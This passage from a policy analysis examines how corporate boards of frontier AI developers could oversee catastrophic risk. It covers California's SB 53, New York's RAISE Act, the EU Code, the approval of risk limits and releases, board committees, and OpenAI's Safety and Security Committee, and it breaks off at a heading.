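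This could be valuable to a board because the reports come from the people who assess or manage a model's risks, not from the executives who want to release it. The wording covers the disclosures themselves, so a slide with the number of complaints and an assurance that managers have dealt with them probably would not be enough. A director who has read a specific warning will also find it hard to claim later that nobody told them.

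One weakness of this channel is that quarterly reports can reach directors too late at a company that releases models every few weeks. Suppose Larkfield shares its reports on the last day of each quarter, and a tester reports in early April that managers cut short an evaluation for biological weapons. The tester should have an update by early May, but the directors might not hear of the complaint until 30 June, when the model could already have been on sale for weeks. Quarterly sharing is only the legal minimum, so a board could instruct the company to pass on serious reports within a day or two.

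Only "covered employees" have a right to use the channel, and the law defines them as employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety evaluator clearly qualifies, but a salesperson who learns that a customer is misusing a model probably does not, nor does an outside contractor. The company may open the channel to everyone, and would be wise to, because people in other roles also come across risks.

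It is also unclear how many directors must see the reports. The law refers to "officers and directors" without the word "all", so a company might argue that it can send the reports to only the chief executive and one or two board members. Oversight would then be poor, particularly if those board members were executives. When a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person, but the law does not expressly forbid it from doing so. A careful company would forbid this in its own policy.

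An employee who skips the channel and writes to an outside director may have less protection. SB 53 bans retaliation against covered employees who take such concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. A single outside director does not obviously fit any of these categories. The employee might still have a claim under California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact. A company could remove the doubt by including a director among the people who receive reports.

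### California: the penalties

Only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. A large frontier developer can face them if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident, or does not follow its own framework. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, the maximum for one violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. For the largest developers that amount is trivial, although a public lawsuit over safety might hurt their reputation more than their finances.

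The company pays these penalties, and SB 53 creates none for individual directors. The penalties also do not directly cover the duty to share anonymous reports with the board, because that duty is in the Labor Code and the penalties apply to a chapter of another code. The Labor Code provisions have their own remedies, such as letting an employee ask a court for an order against retaliation and recover legal fees after winning a case. But nobody outside the company is likely to notice if directors never receive the reports. The company could close this gap by describing the channel in its published framework as one of its governance practices. Failing to run the channel as described would then breach the framework, which the attorney general can penalise.

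### New York: senior personnel come and go

New York briefly went further than California. The version of the RAISE Act that the governor signed on 19 December 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), required a developer's written safety protocol to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". Neither the Seoul commitments nor SB 53 requires developers to name someone senior. The Act did not define "senior personnel", so a developer could have chosen a chief risk officer, a general counsel or perhaps a director.

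That requirement is no longer in the Act. The governor signed an amended version, negotiated with lawmakers, on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a notice from the law firm Wiley. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Cooley, explains that the amendment replaced the safety protocol, including the clause on senior personnel, with a "frontier AI framework" like California's. The New York State Senate's text of the amendment has the same line about internal governance practices as SB 53. The amended Act assigns no responsibilities to senior personnel and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

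The Act requires a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services every two years, and sooner if the details change. The statement must name a first, second and third point of contact for the government's questions, none of whom has to be a director or executive. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it. The Act does not require developers to tell the office which directors, if any, monitor catastrophic risk.

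The amendment also removed a ban on deploying a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The developer would have had to apply that test before each release, and its board could have insisted on seeing the reasoning. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. The final Act has no whistleblower protections, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes, so New York has no equivalent of California's quarterly reports to directors.

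New York's law is stricter in a few respects. It requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, while California's requires only the developer's approach, so a single sentence on governance might satisfy California's law but not New York's. Most large developers will have to comply with both because the two laws use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, and a company that publishes one framework for the whole country would need to meet the stricter wording. New York also allows only 72 hours for reporting a critical safety incident. The Act does not require anyone to tell the board within that time, so the regulator could easily learn of an incident before the board does.

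New York could address the role of directors without passing another law. The new office decides what information the disclosure statement must contain, and it can make rules to implement the Act, including extra reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. It might ask each developer which board member or committee oversees catastrophic risk. A duty for boards to oversee that risk would be harder to fit within the office's powers, which mainly concern information.

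### Has Washington changed either law?

Federal action in 2026 has not displaced either law, though several proposals could. President Trump warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI, but ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that six months later they were increasingly doing so.

The more serious threat comes from Congress. On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft bill that would override some state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (quoted in Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*) and would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In July,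 House members introduced a separate bill covering audits and transparency reports for frontier developers. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, traces that bill to a broader proposal called the Great American AI Act.

These were among dozens of AI bills before Congress by mid-September, as Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. According to Addicting Info's explainer *Who gets to regulate AI?*, there was still no comprehensive federal AI law in late October.

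If Congress did override state law, California's rules would stop applying without a dispute over their wording, because SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. The anonymous channel might survive, because California could argue that a rule about how companies handle employees' complaints is employment law and does not target model development. If that argument failed, directors would lose the only information that either state law requires a developer to give them.

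### The instruments compared

The table includes the EU Code for comparison because it is the only one of the four that gives a company's overseers a defined role.

| Instrument | Binding? | Does it name the board? | What it asks of the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | No | No | Nothing directly; the company assigns roles, responsibilities and resources |
| EU Code, Commitment 8 (2025) | Voluntary to sign | Yes, as the "management body" | To oversee resources for managing systemic risk; a board committee or independent body can oversee the risk processes |
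| California's SB 53 (2025) | Yes | Yes, "directors", in one provision | Nothing beyond receiving anonymous staff reports and the company's responses at least quarterly |
| New York's RAISE Act (as amended in 2026) | Yes, from 1 January 2027 | No | Nothing directly; the company describes its internal governance practices in detail |

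## Which systemic risk decisions should the board take?

The Code calls for a company's overseers to monitor its risk processes, and the Seoul commitments and the two state laws call for even less from directors. None of them lists the decisions a board should take itself. A board could leave every decision on systemic risk to the chief executive and read the reports, or it could require its own approval for every model. The options are easier to compare as four degrees of board involvement, each with different requirements for the company.

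### Four degrees of involvement

At the lowest level of involvement, managers make the decisions and the board only learns what they decided and why. OpenAI, for example, has promised its board regular reports on the technical assessment of its models and on monitoring after release. The board needs the right to ask for more detail and needs the reports early enough to act on them, since a report that arrives after a launch can influence only the next one.

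A board can also approve the safety framework and the risk limits in it. Managers then apply the limits to each model without returning to the board, but they need its approval to change them. To make this decision, the board needs a draft with limits precise enough that a breach can be recognized, and an explanation of how much harm each limit would allow.

A board can go further and hold the power to stop or reverse managers' decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), the chief executive or a delegate accepts the remaining risk and decides whether to deploy a model, and the board may reverse that decision. OpenAI (2025) also described a board committee with authority to delay a major release until managers resolve safety concerns. A Delaware board ordinarily has such a power anyway, because managers work under its direction, but it may lack the chance to use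 it. It needs notice before a decision takes effect, someone willing to raise concerns, and a way to meet within days. Some decisions also cannot be reversed, such as publishing a model's weights, whereas a board can still order managers to withdraw a model from sale.

At the highest degree of involvement, the board must approve each major step before it goes ahead. Directors then need the full evidence on the model, advisers who can explain it, and time to read it. The company also needs an agreed list of the steps that count as major.

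A board can be more involved in some decisions than in others. It might approve the limits, keep the power to stop releases, and only receive reports on minor updates.

### What the Code implies

Measures 4.1, 4.2 and 7.2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* set out the Code's rules on acceptable risk. Under Measure 4.1, a signatory writes its own acceptance criteria. For each systemic risk, it normally defines tiers, or levels of risk, based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The signatory must explain how it will use the tiers to judge whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin, because tests may not bring out a model's full abilities and users may get around its safeguards.

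Measure 4.2 allows the signatory to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, the signatory must address them before going further. It may have to add safeguards, or restrict or withdraw the model, and it must then reassess the risks. Measure 7.2 requires the Model Report to justify in detail the conclusion that the risks are acceptable, to state the foreseeable conditions under which that conclusion would no longer hold, and to describe how the signatory decided to proceed.

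All these duties fall on the signatory as a whole, and the Code leaves the company to decide who carries them out.

The Code requires a signatory to have a confirmed framework at least two weeks before it places its model on the market, but it does not require the board to confirm it. The glossary defines a confirmed document as one that has "received required approvals under the applicable governance procedures", and the company sets those procedures itself. The general counsel's signature is therefore enough if the company's procedures require nothing more. The Code comes closest to board approval in an example for small and mid-sized firms, whose overseers might approve the periodic assessment of the framework.

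The Code requires little more of overseers than the lowest degree of involvement, since nobody can oversee a process without information about it, but it permits the other three degrees. Measure 7.2 puts some pressure on companies, because a company whose chief executive alone accepted a grave risk would have to describe that to the AI Office.

### Who should set the limit?

Executives gain from a fast release, while much of the harm from an unsafe one would fall on people outside the company. If executives also set the limit on risk, they can raise it whenever a promising model comes close to exceeding it. Requiring board approval for the limit gives a say to outside directors, who are not responsible for delivering the launch.

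Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that regulators, rather than companies, should ideally set risk tolerance through democratically legitimate processes. They define risk tolerance as the total level of risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems. They cite aviation, where the US regulator limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, or one per 114,155 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. CFG, a European think tank, found that government agencies also commonly define acceptable risk in nuclear energy, food and pharmaceuticals.

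This view has support in politics and partial support in the industry. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) concludes that decisions about the risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". The first gap it lists in Britain's arrangements is that acceptable harms and risk thresholds are not defined. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) accepts that third parties overseeing all the relevant developers would probably be the best judges of whether a company's safety argument is good enough.

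But the Code leaves the criteria to each signatory, and neither California nor New York has set an acceptable probability of catastrophe. Campos and colleagues accept that developers must set their own tolerance while regulators have not, and want them to set it explicitly, after consulting the public and seeking guidance from regulators. They argue that a company that never states a tolerance still implies one through its choice of safeguards, but most outsiders cannot tell what it is.

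Their method also suggests how a board could approve limits without doing the engineers' work. The company starts with a risk tolerance, such as their invented example of a 1 percent risk per year of about $500 million in economic damage. Specialists translate it into two measurable thresholds: a level of capability, such as a score of 60 percent on a test of hacking skill, and the level of security the company must have in place once a model reaches that score. Setting any two of the three values determines the third.

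Directors can use their own judgement to debate the tolerance, since it concerns how much harm is bearable, and can ask independent specialists to check the thresholds. Translating the tolerance into thresholds is still imprecise because, according to the paper, the link between capabilities and risk is hard to quantify with current methods. A board that approves a 1 percent limit should therefore not assume that anyone can measure whether the company is keeping to it.

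A board is an imperfect stand-in for the public. Its directors answer to shareholders, may own shares themselves, and have no democratic mandate to decide how much danger strangers should bear. That is a good reason to want regulators to set the limit. Until they do, approval by outside directors is better than leaving the limit to executives, whose conflict of interest is usually greater.

The timing of approval also matters. Campos and colleagues recommend setting the tolerance and thresholds before the final training run, partly because developers face more pressure to compromise as a release deadline approaches. A board that first discusses the limit after a finished model has exceeded it will find it very hard to say no.

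Changes to a limit need the same approval as the original limit. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its framework after a model called Astra neared a critical cyber threshold. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model got that far, so the revision alone isn't evidence of bad faith, and the new rules may be stricter. Even so, outside directors should approve any limit that executives rewrite with a particular model in mind.

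In its current policy, Anthropic dropped an earlier commitment to reduce its models' risks to acceptable levels regardless of what its rivals did. Anthropic argues that the world could end up less safe if one careful developer paused while others continued. Whether or not that is right, the change affects how much risk outsiders bear, so it is a decision for the board.

A board's approval of risk limits achieves little when the limits are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every developer it examined below 25 percent on defining risk tolerance, and found that thresholds often relied on subjective words such as "severe". A board that approves a ban on "unacceptable" risk leaves whoever interprets that word to decide which risks the company accepts.

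### Should the board approve every release?

Even when a limit is precise, someone has to judge whether a model has reached it. OpenAI, for example, makes a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence, of which test scores are only one part. Whoever makes that judgement has much of the control over what the limit allows in practice. This is a good argument for having the board approve each release, especially when the company plans to publish a model's weights, because it cannot take them back.

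The most obvious objection to a board vote on every release is that a board that meets once a quarter could not vote in time. The European Commission's chapter waives the six-monthly update of a Model Report when a signatory will release a more capable model in less than a month, so it evidently allows for releases that close together. Some releases also add little risk because they are smaller or slightly altered versions of a model the company has already assessed, and a board that voted on every update would soon stop reading the papers. The Code makes allowances for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, such as not requiring a signatory to publish a summary of the Model Report. Anthropic's policy suggests that a developer might provide one analysis for a whole category of models.

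The board can delegate some of these decisions. A committee or a single director can give approval between full meetings, and managers can release anything that stays clearly within the limits.

Another option is to require the board's approval only when a specified trigger occurs. A model reaching a new risk tier is the natural trigger, because the company's earlier evidence about its safeguards may not hold for a more capable model. The board could add others, such as the first publication of a model's weights, or a disagreement between the executive responsible for a risk and the one who monitors it. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic's board and an outside trust must approve the company's risk report if the decision to proceed depends partly on marginal risk. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what other developers'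 models already create.

Someone must decide whether a trigger has occurred, and a head of research who wants to avoid a board meeting could conclude that a model falls just short of the next tier. A safer rule would require approval whenever the company cannot rule out that the model has reached the tier, and would leave that judgement to the risk monitor. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* reports that the company has sometimes treated models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, without direct evidence that they had.

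A lack of information is harder to fix. Campos and colleagues warn that managers at each level have an incentive to pass on good news, so senior managers may receive only a small fraction of what they need to know. The board is one level further up, so it could easily approve a weak case for release, and its approval would then make the case look stronger than it was.

Taking fewer decisions helps the board because directors can spend a day on each instead of ten minutes. A second opinion from someone who does not depend on the executives would help more, because without one, board approval adds little to the chief executive's own decision. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, with clear ways to escalate what they find. A developer could let them escalate directly to the board.

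Board approval can also blur accountability. If an approved model causes harm, the chief executive can point out that the directors agreed to it, and the directors must then investigate a decision they took part in. A company can reduce this problem if the executive who owns the risk first states in writing why the risks are acceptable, and remains accountable for that statement whatever the board decides. The board then only consents or refuses. A German supervisory board can likewise withhold consent from a major transaction, although it may not manage the company.

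Together these objections make a convincing case against board approval of every release. They are much weaker against board approval of only the few releases that take a developer into a new tier, because directors would have time to study those.

### Training and internal use

A board that considers only releases will come to some risks late, because a model can be dangerous before any customer has used it. Campos and colleagues note that people could lose control of a model during training. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks are now emerging earlier, while companies are still developing their models. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists weak controls on training and on use before release among its ten gaps.

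Measure 4.2 applies to a model's development, release and use, which under the Code includes the signatory's own use. But signatories need not complete a full risk assessment until just before release, unless earlier results show that one is needed. Until then, they can run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, such as a certain amount of training compute. A board that wants a say before release has to write that into the company's rules.

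The start of a large training run is a convenient time for the board to ask which tiers the model might reach and whether the safeguards for them will be ready in time, since the board may have to meet then to approve the spending anyway. Later stages of training need checks too. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Directors would not have time to read every document, but they could approve the standard that all of them must meet.

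The board should decide on internal use separately from external release because the dangers differ. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with different safeguards. A model used inside the company may be able to reach the company's source code or safety tests, which customers never have access to. The board could approve the first wide internal use of any model that may have reached a new tier, and leave small trials to managers.

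Board approval is too slow for emergencies. If a model in training starts to behave dangerously, staff may have only minutes to respond. The company could let the risk monitor and senior engineers pause a run immediately, but require the consent of the board or its delegate to restart it after a serious incident. This would make a run harder to restart than to stop, which is appropriate when a mistake could be irreversible.

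### A model nears a new tier

OpenAI faced this situation in 2026. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and on 1 September *Path to Astra* announced that it did. With the right tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The announcements came only two weeks apart, so a board in this position may have to act quickly.

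Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer, has by now appointed a chief risk officer with no role in research. Its framework sets a similar tier at 60 percent on a hacking test. Models that score above 60 percent require tighter security and may be sold only to vetted customers. Midway through training, a new model scores 57 percent. The head of research says the model is below the tier, while the risk officer believes better prompting would raise its score past 60. Larkfield has to decide whether to continue training, whether its engineers may use the model, and later whether to release it.

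| What the board does | Who sets the limit | Who decides on further training and internal use | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives information | Executives | Executives | Executives |
| Approves the framework and its limits | The board | Executives, within the limits | Executives, within the limits |
| Can stop or reverse decisions | Executives | Executives, unless the board steps in | Executives, unless the board steps in |
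| Approves each major step | Executives, unless the board approves limits too | The board | The board |

If the board only receives information, the chief executive can side with the head of research and put the model on general sale. The directors might find out at their next quarterly meeting.

If the board approved the limits, the result depends on how carefully it did so. If it included a five-point safety margin, a score of 57 already triggers the stricter safeguards, and the chief executive cannot waive them without asking the board to change the framework. Without a margin, the executives settle the dispute among themselves.

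The board's power to stop a release works only if the risk officer can go straight to the directors, who could then order more tests or block the release. If all the officer's warnings pass through the chief executive, the board may never learn about the risk.

If the board approves each major step, it meets three times about this one model. It also has to take sides in a technical dispute over what a score of 57 means, which it can't do well without its own advisers.

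Larkfield would do better with a mixture. The board would approve the limit and the margin before training began. A score of 57 would automatically trigger the stricter safeguards, and the executives could continue training under them. The board would have to approve wide internal use and, later, the release, because the risk officer cannot rule out that the model is in the new tier. Once the board had approved the first model in that tier, later versions with the same safeguards would need its approval only if the risk officer found that their abilities had grown materially.

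## Should a committee of the board do the overseeing?

Approving risk limits, or the first model in a new tier, takes more preparation than most directors can fit around a quarterly meeting. Boards usually handle such work through committees. A board committee is a small group of directors who make recommendations to the full board or decide some matters on its behalf. The full board chooses the members, can normally change the committee's powers, and remains responsible for overseeing the company.

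### Audit, risk and safety committees

Most listed companies have an audit committee, which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires in the US. It checks the accounts and hears from the auditors. Separate risk committees are most common in finance. Schuett (2022) writes in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* that regulators paid these committees more attention after the 2007–2008 financial crisis, which widespread failures of risk management had helped to cause. Safety committees have no standard form. At a frontier AI developer, one would focus on the harm the company's models could do to other people.

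| Committee | Main subject | Usual members | Who reports to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Accounts and internal controls | Mainly non-executive directors | Internal and external auditors |
| Risk | Risks to the company as a whole | Mainly non-executive directors | Chief risk officer |
| Safety | Harm from the company's products or operations | Varies | Heads of safety and security |

Campos and colleagues treat audit and risk committees as near equivalents because a board typically has one committee that focuses on risk, under either name. The EU Code gives both as examples of a committee that could oversee systemic risk. For a frontier developer, the choice matters more than this suggests. An audit committee already has a direct line to internal audit, but its members may know much more about accounting than AI, and they will be busy with the company's finances if it is preparing to sell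 shares. A risk committee may spend its time on lawsuits and reputation, since Schuett observes that societal risks from AI are usually not a major concern for risk teams at big technology companies. A safety committee has the right subject but no customary link to internal audit, so the board would have to create one.

The best choice probably depends on which committees the company already has. Schuett advises big technology companies to widen the duties of their existing risk and audit teams, partly because a new risk team for AI alone could leave people unsure who is responsible. The same reasoning favours extending an existing committee at a group like Alphabet. A young lab with no risk committee has fewer existing roles to disrupt and can create one for the purpose. Either way, the committee's remit should mention harm to people outside the company, or its members may reasonably assume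 their job is to protect shareholders.

### The researchers' case

Campos and colleagues argue that senior managers can focus too much on short-term performance, and that only the board both oversees their decisions and has the specific task of considering a longer horizon. This is a good argument for board oversight, but it applies equally to a full board without committees. The case for a committee is more practical. Three or four directors can read a long evaluation and question the people who wrote it without the chief executive, who often sits on the full board. A committee also makes it clear which directors are responsible for noticing problems.

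Schuett's article proposes ways for AI companies to assign and coordinate risk management roles under the three lines model. One of his three main arguments for the model is that it would help boards oversee management. Non-executive directors work part-time and depend heavily on what executives tell them, so they need "an independent ally in the company". He assigns that role to internal audit, and adds a reporting line from the chief risk officer to the risk committee. With better information, a board can use powers that nobody else in the company has. Schuett's examples are replacing a chief executive who repeatedly puts profit before safety, and blocking a partnership with the military.

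These ideas have some expert support. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, invited 92 specialists to rate 50 practices for "AGI labs", meaning companies that aim to build AI at least as capable as people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Fifty-one replied between 26 April and 8 May 2023, about half of whom worked at such labs. Thirty-seven rated an optional statement proposing a permanent board committee to oversee the lab's risk management.

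| Practice | Answers | Agreed | Disagreed | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board risk committee | 37 | 81.1% | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Chief risk officer | 38 | 78.9% | 2.6% | 10.5% |
| Internal audit team that reports to the board | 51 | 86.3% | 5.9% | 0% |
| Outside audits of governance | 37 | 86.5% | 2.7% | 5.4% |
| Risk assessment before deployment | 51 | 98.0% | 0% | 0% |

Thirty respondents favoured a board risk committee, 20 of them strongly, and two strongly opposed it. Support was solid, though slightly below the survey's average of 85.2 percent agreement per practice. Respondents from the labs rated the committee a little higher than academics and people from civil society did, but the groups were too small for the difference to mean much.

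The survey is better evidence that the idea was uncontroversial than that it works. Schuett and colleagues suspect that their abstract wording raised agreement. Respondents could agree that a lab should have a risk committee while disagreeing about its powers, and the researchers did not ask for their reasons. They also acknowledge that their invitation list probably favoured experts they already knew. In 2023, they found no public sign that any of the labs had a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team.

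Evidence from other industries is thin too. Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether the three lines model as a whole reduces risk. Research on internal audit alone is somewhat more encouraging. For example, a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at German multinationals compared audited business units with unaudited ones, and managers of the audited units perceived a greater fall in risk. But perceived risk can fall without actual risk falling, and AI developers differ from those companies. The argument for a committee therefore rests mostly on reasoning about incentives and on long practice in other industries.

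### Designing the committee

A committee's value depends on details that the survey did not specify. The most basic is whether its members are independent of management. A chief executive who sits on the committee helps judge their own decisions, and staff may hesitate to criticise those decisions in front of them. Executives can attend to present evidence and answer questions, but the members should also meet without them. Other ties to the company can matter as much as a job there. A director with a large shareholding may have more to gain from a fast release than many employees do.

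The board should also give the committee a written charter that lists its duties, the decisions it can take and the documents it must receive. Without one, managers can treat each request for information as a favour, and the committee's role can shrink whenever an active chair leaves. The charter should specify who may change it. If executives can vote on changes, they can weaken the committee shortly before a difficult decision.

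Committee members should be able to question the people who tested a model without the testers' managers in the room. This helps bad news reach the board, since a summary may leave out a tester's doubts. Members also need outside advisers for questions on which the whole company shares the same assumptions or the same interest in release. Ideally the committee chooses these advisers and pays them from its own budget, since an adviser who relies on the chief executive for future work has a reason to be agreeable.

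The committee's regular meetings should follow the company's schedule of training runs and releases, and the chair and the risk monitor should each be able to call an extra meeting at a day or two's notice. In September 2026 OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models and, the following week, announced that it was holding back a new model. A committee with four fixed meetings a year could not have contributed to either decision unless somebody called an extra one.

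The last design choice is whether the committee can delay or reverse a decision or only recommend that the full board do so. A committee that only advises must persuade a board that includes the chief executive, possibly while the launch date approaches. If the committee can delay a release, managers must satisfy it before they proceed when the evidence is unclear. It makes sense to let the committee delay a release alone, because some releases cannot be undone, and to leave permanent cancellation to the full board. The usual objection is that a few directors might block a valuable product for poor reasons, but the full board can lift a delay that turns out to be unnecessary.

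### What can go wrong

The other directors may stop paying attention to systemic risk once a committee oversees it. Schuett quotes a similar criticism of the three lines model, that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". A company can limit this problem by sending the committee's papers to all the outside directors and having the full board approve the risk limits. Larkfield, the fictional developer with five outside directors, might put three of them on a committee and invite the other two to attend. On a board with only three outside directors, a committee of all three would do little more than exclude the executives, though that alone may justify it.

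The committee's dependence on management for information is more serious. Managers choose the tests, interpret the results and write most of the committee's papers, and directors cannot ask about a problem that nobody has mentioned. Internal audit helps because its staff can look inside the company on the directors' behalf. Schuett would use outside auditors to complement internal audit rather than replace it, because they may lack context, may not see sensitive research, and typically give only a snapshot in time.

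Internal auditors also have weaknesses. In other industries, people often think they intervene too late, and some side with the managers they are supposed to monitor. Schuett attributes this mainly to how companies set up the function and whom they hire. That is plausible, so a committee must oversee internal audit as well as rely on it as its main source of independent information. The committee should have a say in the appointment, pay and dismissal of the head of internal audit.

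Committee members also have other jobs. A committee makes better use of directors' limited hours, but three part-time directors will never follow a company's research as closely as its head of research does. They don't need to if they limit themselves to the most serious decisions and have help. A developer could give the committee one or two full-time analysts who report to its chair, which would cost very little compared with training a model. It could also pay members enough to spend several days a month on the work, although very high pay could make them reluctant to risk losing their seats.

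These problems weaken the case for a largely nominal committee, but they are not good reasons to return the work to the full board, whose members are just as busy and depend on the same executives. A committee of outside directors is better for most frontier developers, provided it has its own sources of information and can delay a release.

### OpenAI's committee: from advice to oversight

The best-documented example is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which the board formed on 28 May 2024, shortly after two senior figures, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Leike said that safety had lost out to "shiny products" (Fortune, 2024).

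The committee began as an advisory group. Its four directors included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the board's chair, Bret Taylor, who led it. According to OpenAI (2024), five company experts were also members, including the chief scientist and the head of preparedness, and OpenAI was to retain outside security specialists to support the committee. It had 90 days to review the company's safeguards and make recommendations to the full board. Because its members included the chief executive and several senior managers, it was poorly placed to check management.

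The review led to a much stronger design. Altman left the committee in September 2024, and Zico Kolter, director of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, all directors from outside the company's management. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes how company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee would also have regular contact with the safety and security teams and approve a new integrated safety framework.

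The September announcement was less clear about who could delay a release. It gave that authority to the committee "along with the full board", which could mean that either could act alone or that they had to act together. A report in Fortune (2024) left out this qualification and described the committee as run by "an independent board", although its members all sat on OpenAI's own board. By February 2025, OpenAI was saying that the committee could delay a release, without mentioning the full board.

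### What the 2025 agreements provide

OpenAI restructured in October 2025. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls an operating company, OpenAI Group PBC, which develops and sells the models. Each has its own board. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan and agreed not to object after OpenAI accepted conditions, several of which concern the committee. The fullest account is a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025):

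- The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and not to the operating company's.
- It can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the model is within the company's risk thresholds.
- A contract between the two organisations will give it an "effective approval right" over the operating company's actions on safety and security.
- Its chair may not be a director of the operating company, but can attend all of that company's board and committee meetings and must receive the information its directors regularly get.
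- On safety and security, the operating company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and must disregard stockholders' financial interests.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists closely matching commitments. The power to halt a model even when it is within the thresholds is particularly useful, because the committee can act on a danger that the framework did not foresee, and managers cannot end the discussion by showing that a test score falls just below a limit.

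Another advantage of placing the committee in the nonprofit is that its members owe their duties there to the mission and the public, and investors in the operating company cannot vote them out. The drawback is that the committee is further from the work. The chair has a right to the information that the operating company's directors receive, so the chair may not learn of facts that managers keep from those directors. But another clause requires the operating company to provide staff, models and other resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. The committee could use that clause to get time with the engineers who tested a model.

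The committee can stop a release that managers want, but the memorandum does not expressly require it to vote on each one. The "effective approval right" might mean that managers need the committee's consent before every major launch, or only that the committee can veto a launch it objects to. The memorandum leaves the details to the contract and describes the right as consistent with existing practice. This suggests a veto, because OpenAI's framework already left deployment decisions to management, which the board could reverse. The nonprofit's board can change the committee's authority, though it must give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change.

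Critics of the restructuring disagree about how much the powers matter. The coalition Not For Private Gain had urged the attorneys general to block the plan, but its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts the nonprofit's power to halt a release among the most important improvements on the original proposal. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

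The operating company also has an Audit & Risk Committee, made up solely of independent directors. OpenAI therefore has two committees that could arguably oversee systemic risk, and they need a clear division of work. If the operating company is the signatory to the EU Code, the safety committee is not a committee of the signatory's board and would have to qualify as a "suitable independent body". The Audit & Risk Committee would fit the Code's wording more easily, but it does not have the safety committee's documented power to halt a release.

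### Who sits on it

Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reported that the two boards had the same members except for Kolter when the restructuring took effect. Every other member of the committee must therefore also have been a director of the operating company. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, pointed out that this overlap undermines the nonprofit's power to appoint and dismiss the operating company's directors, since the nonprofit's board members would mostly be dismissing themselves. The overlap weakens the committee less, because the rule on disregarding stockholders' interests applies to safety decisions on both boards. But a director who has just approved a revenue target may still find it awkward to hold back the product that would meet it.

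OpenAI promised that within a year at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, would not sit on the operating company's board. By September 2026 the nonprofit had appointed Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, to its board and to the committee, and he had only a non-voting observer's seat at the operating company. This appears to meet Delaware's version of the condition. California's version refers to a "current" director. Read literally, that means someone who was already on the board in October 2025, so OpenAI may have needed to move a second person off the operating company's board.

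The OpenAI Foundation confirmed in the same announcement that Kolter still chaired the committee, but it did not list the other members. It is unclear whether D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman all still serve. A committee with this much authority should have a current public list of members, so that outsiders can judge how many of them also answer for the operating company's results.

### Has it ever delayed a release?

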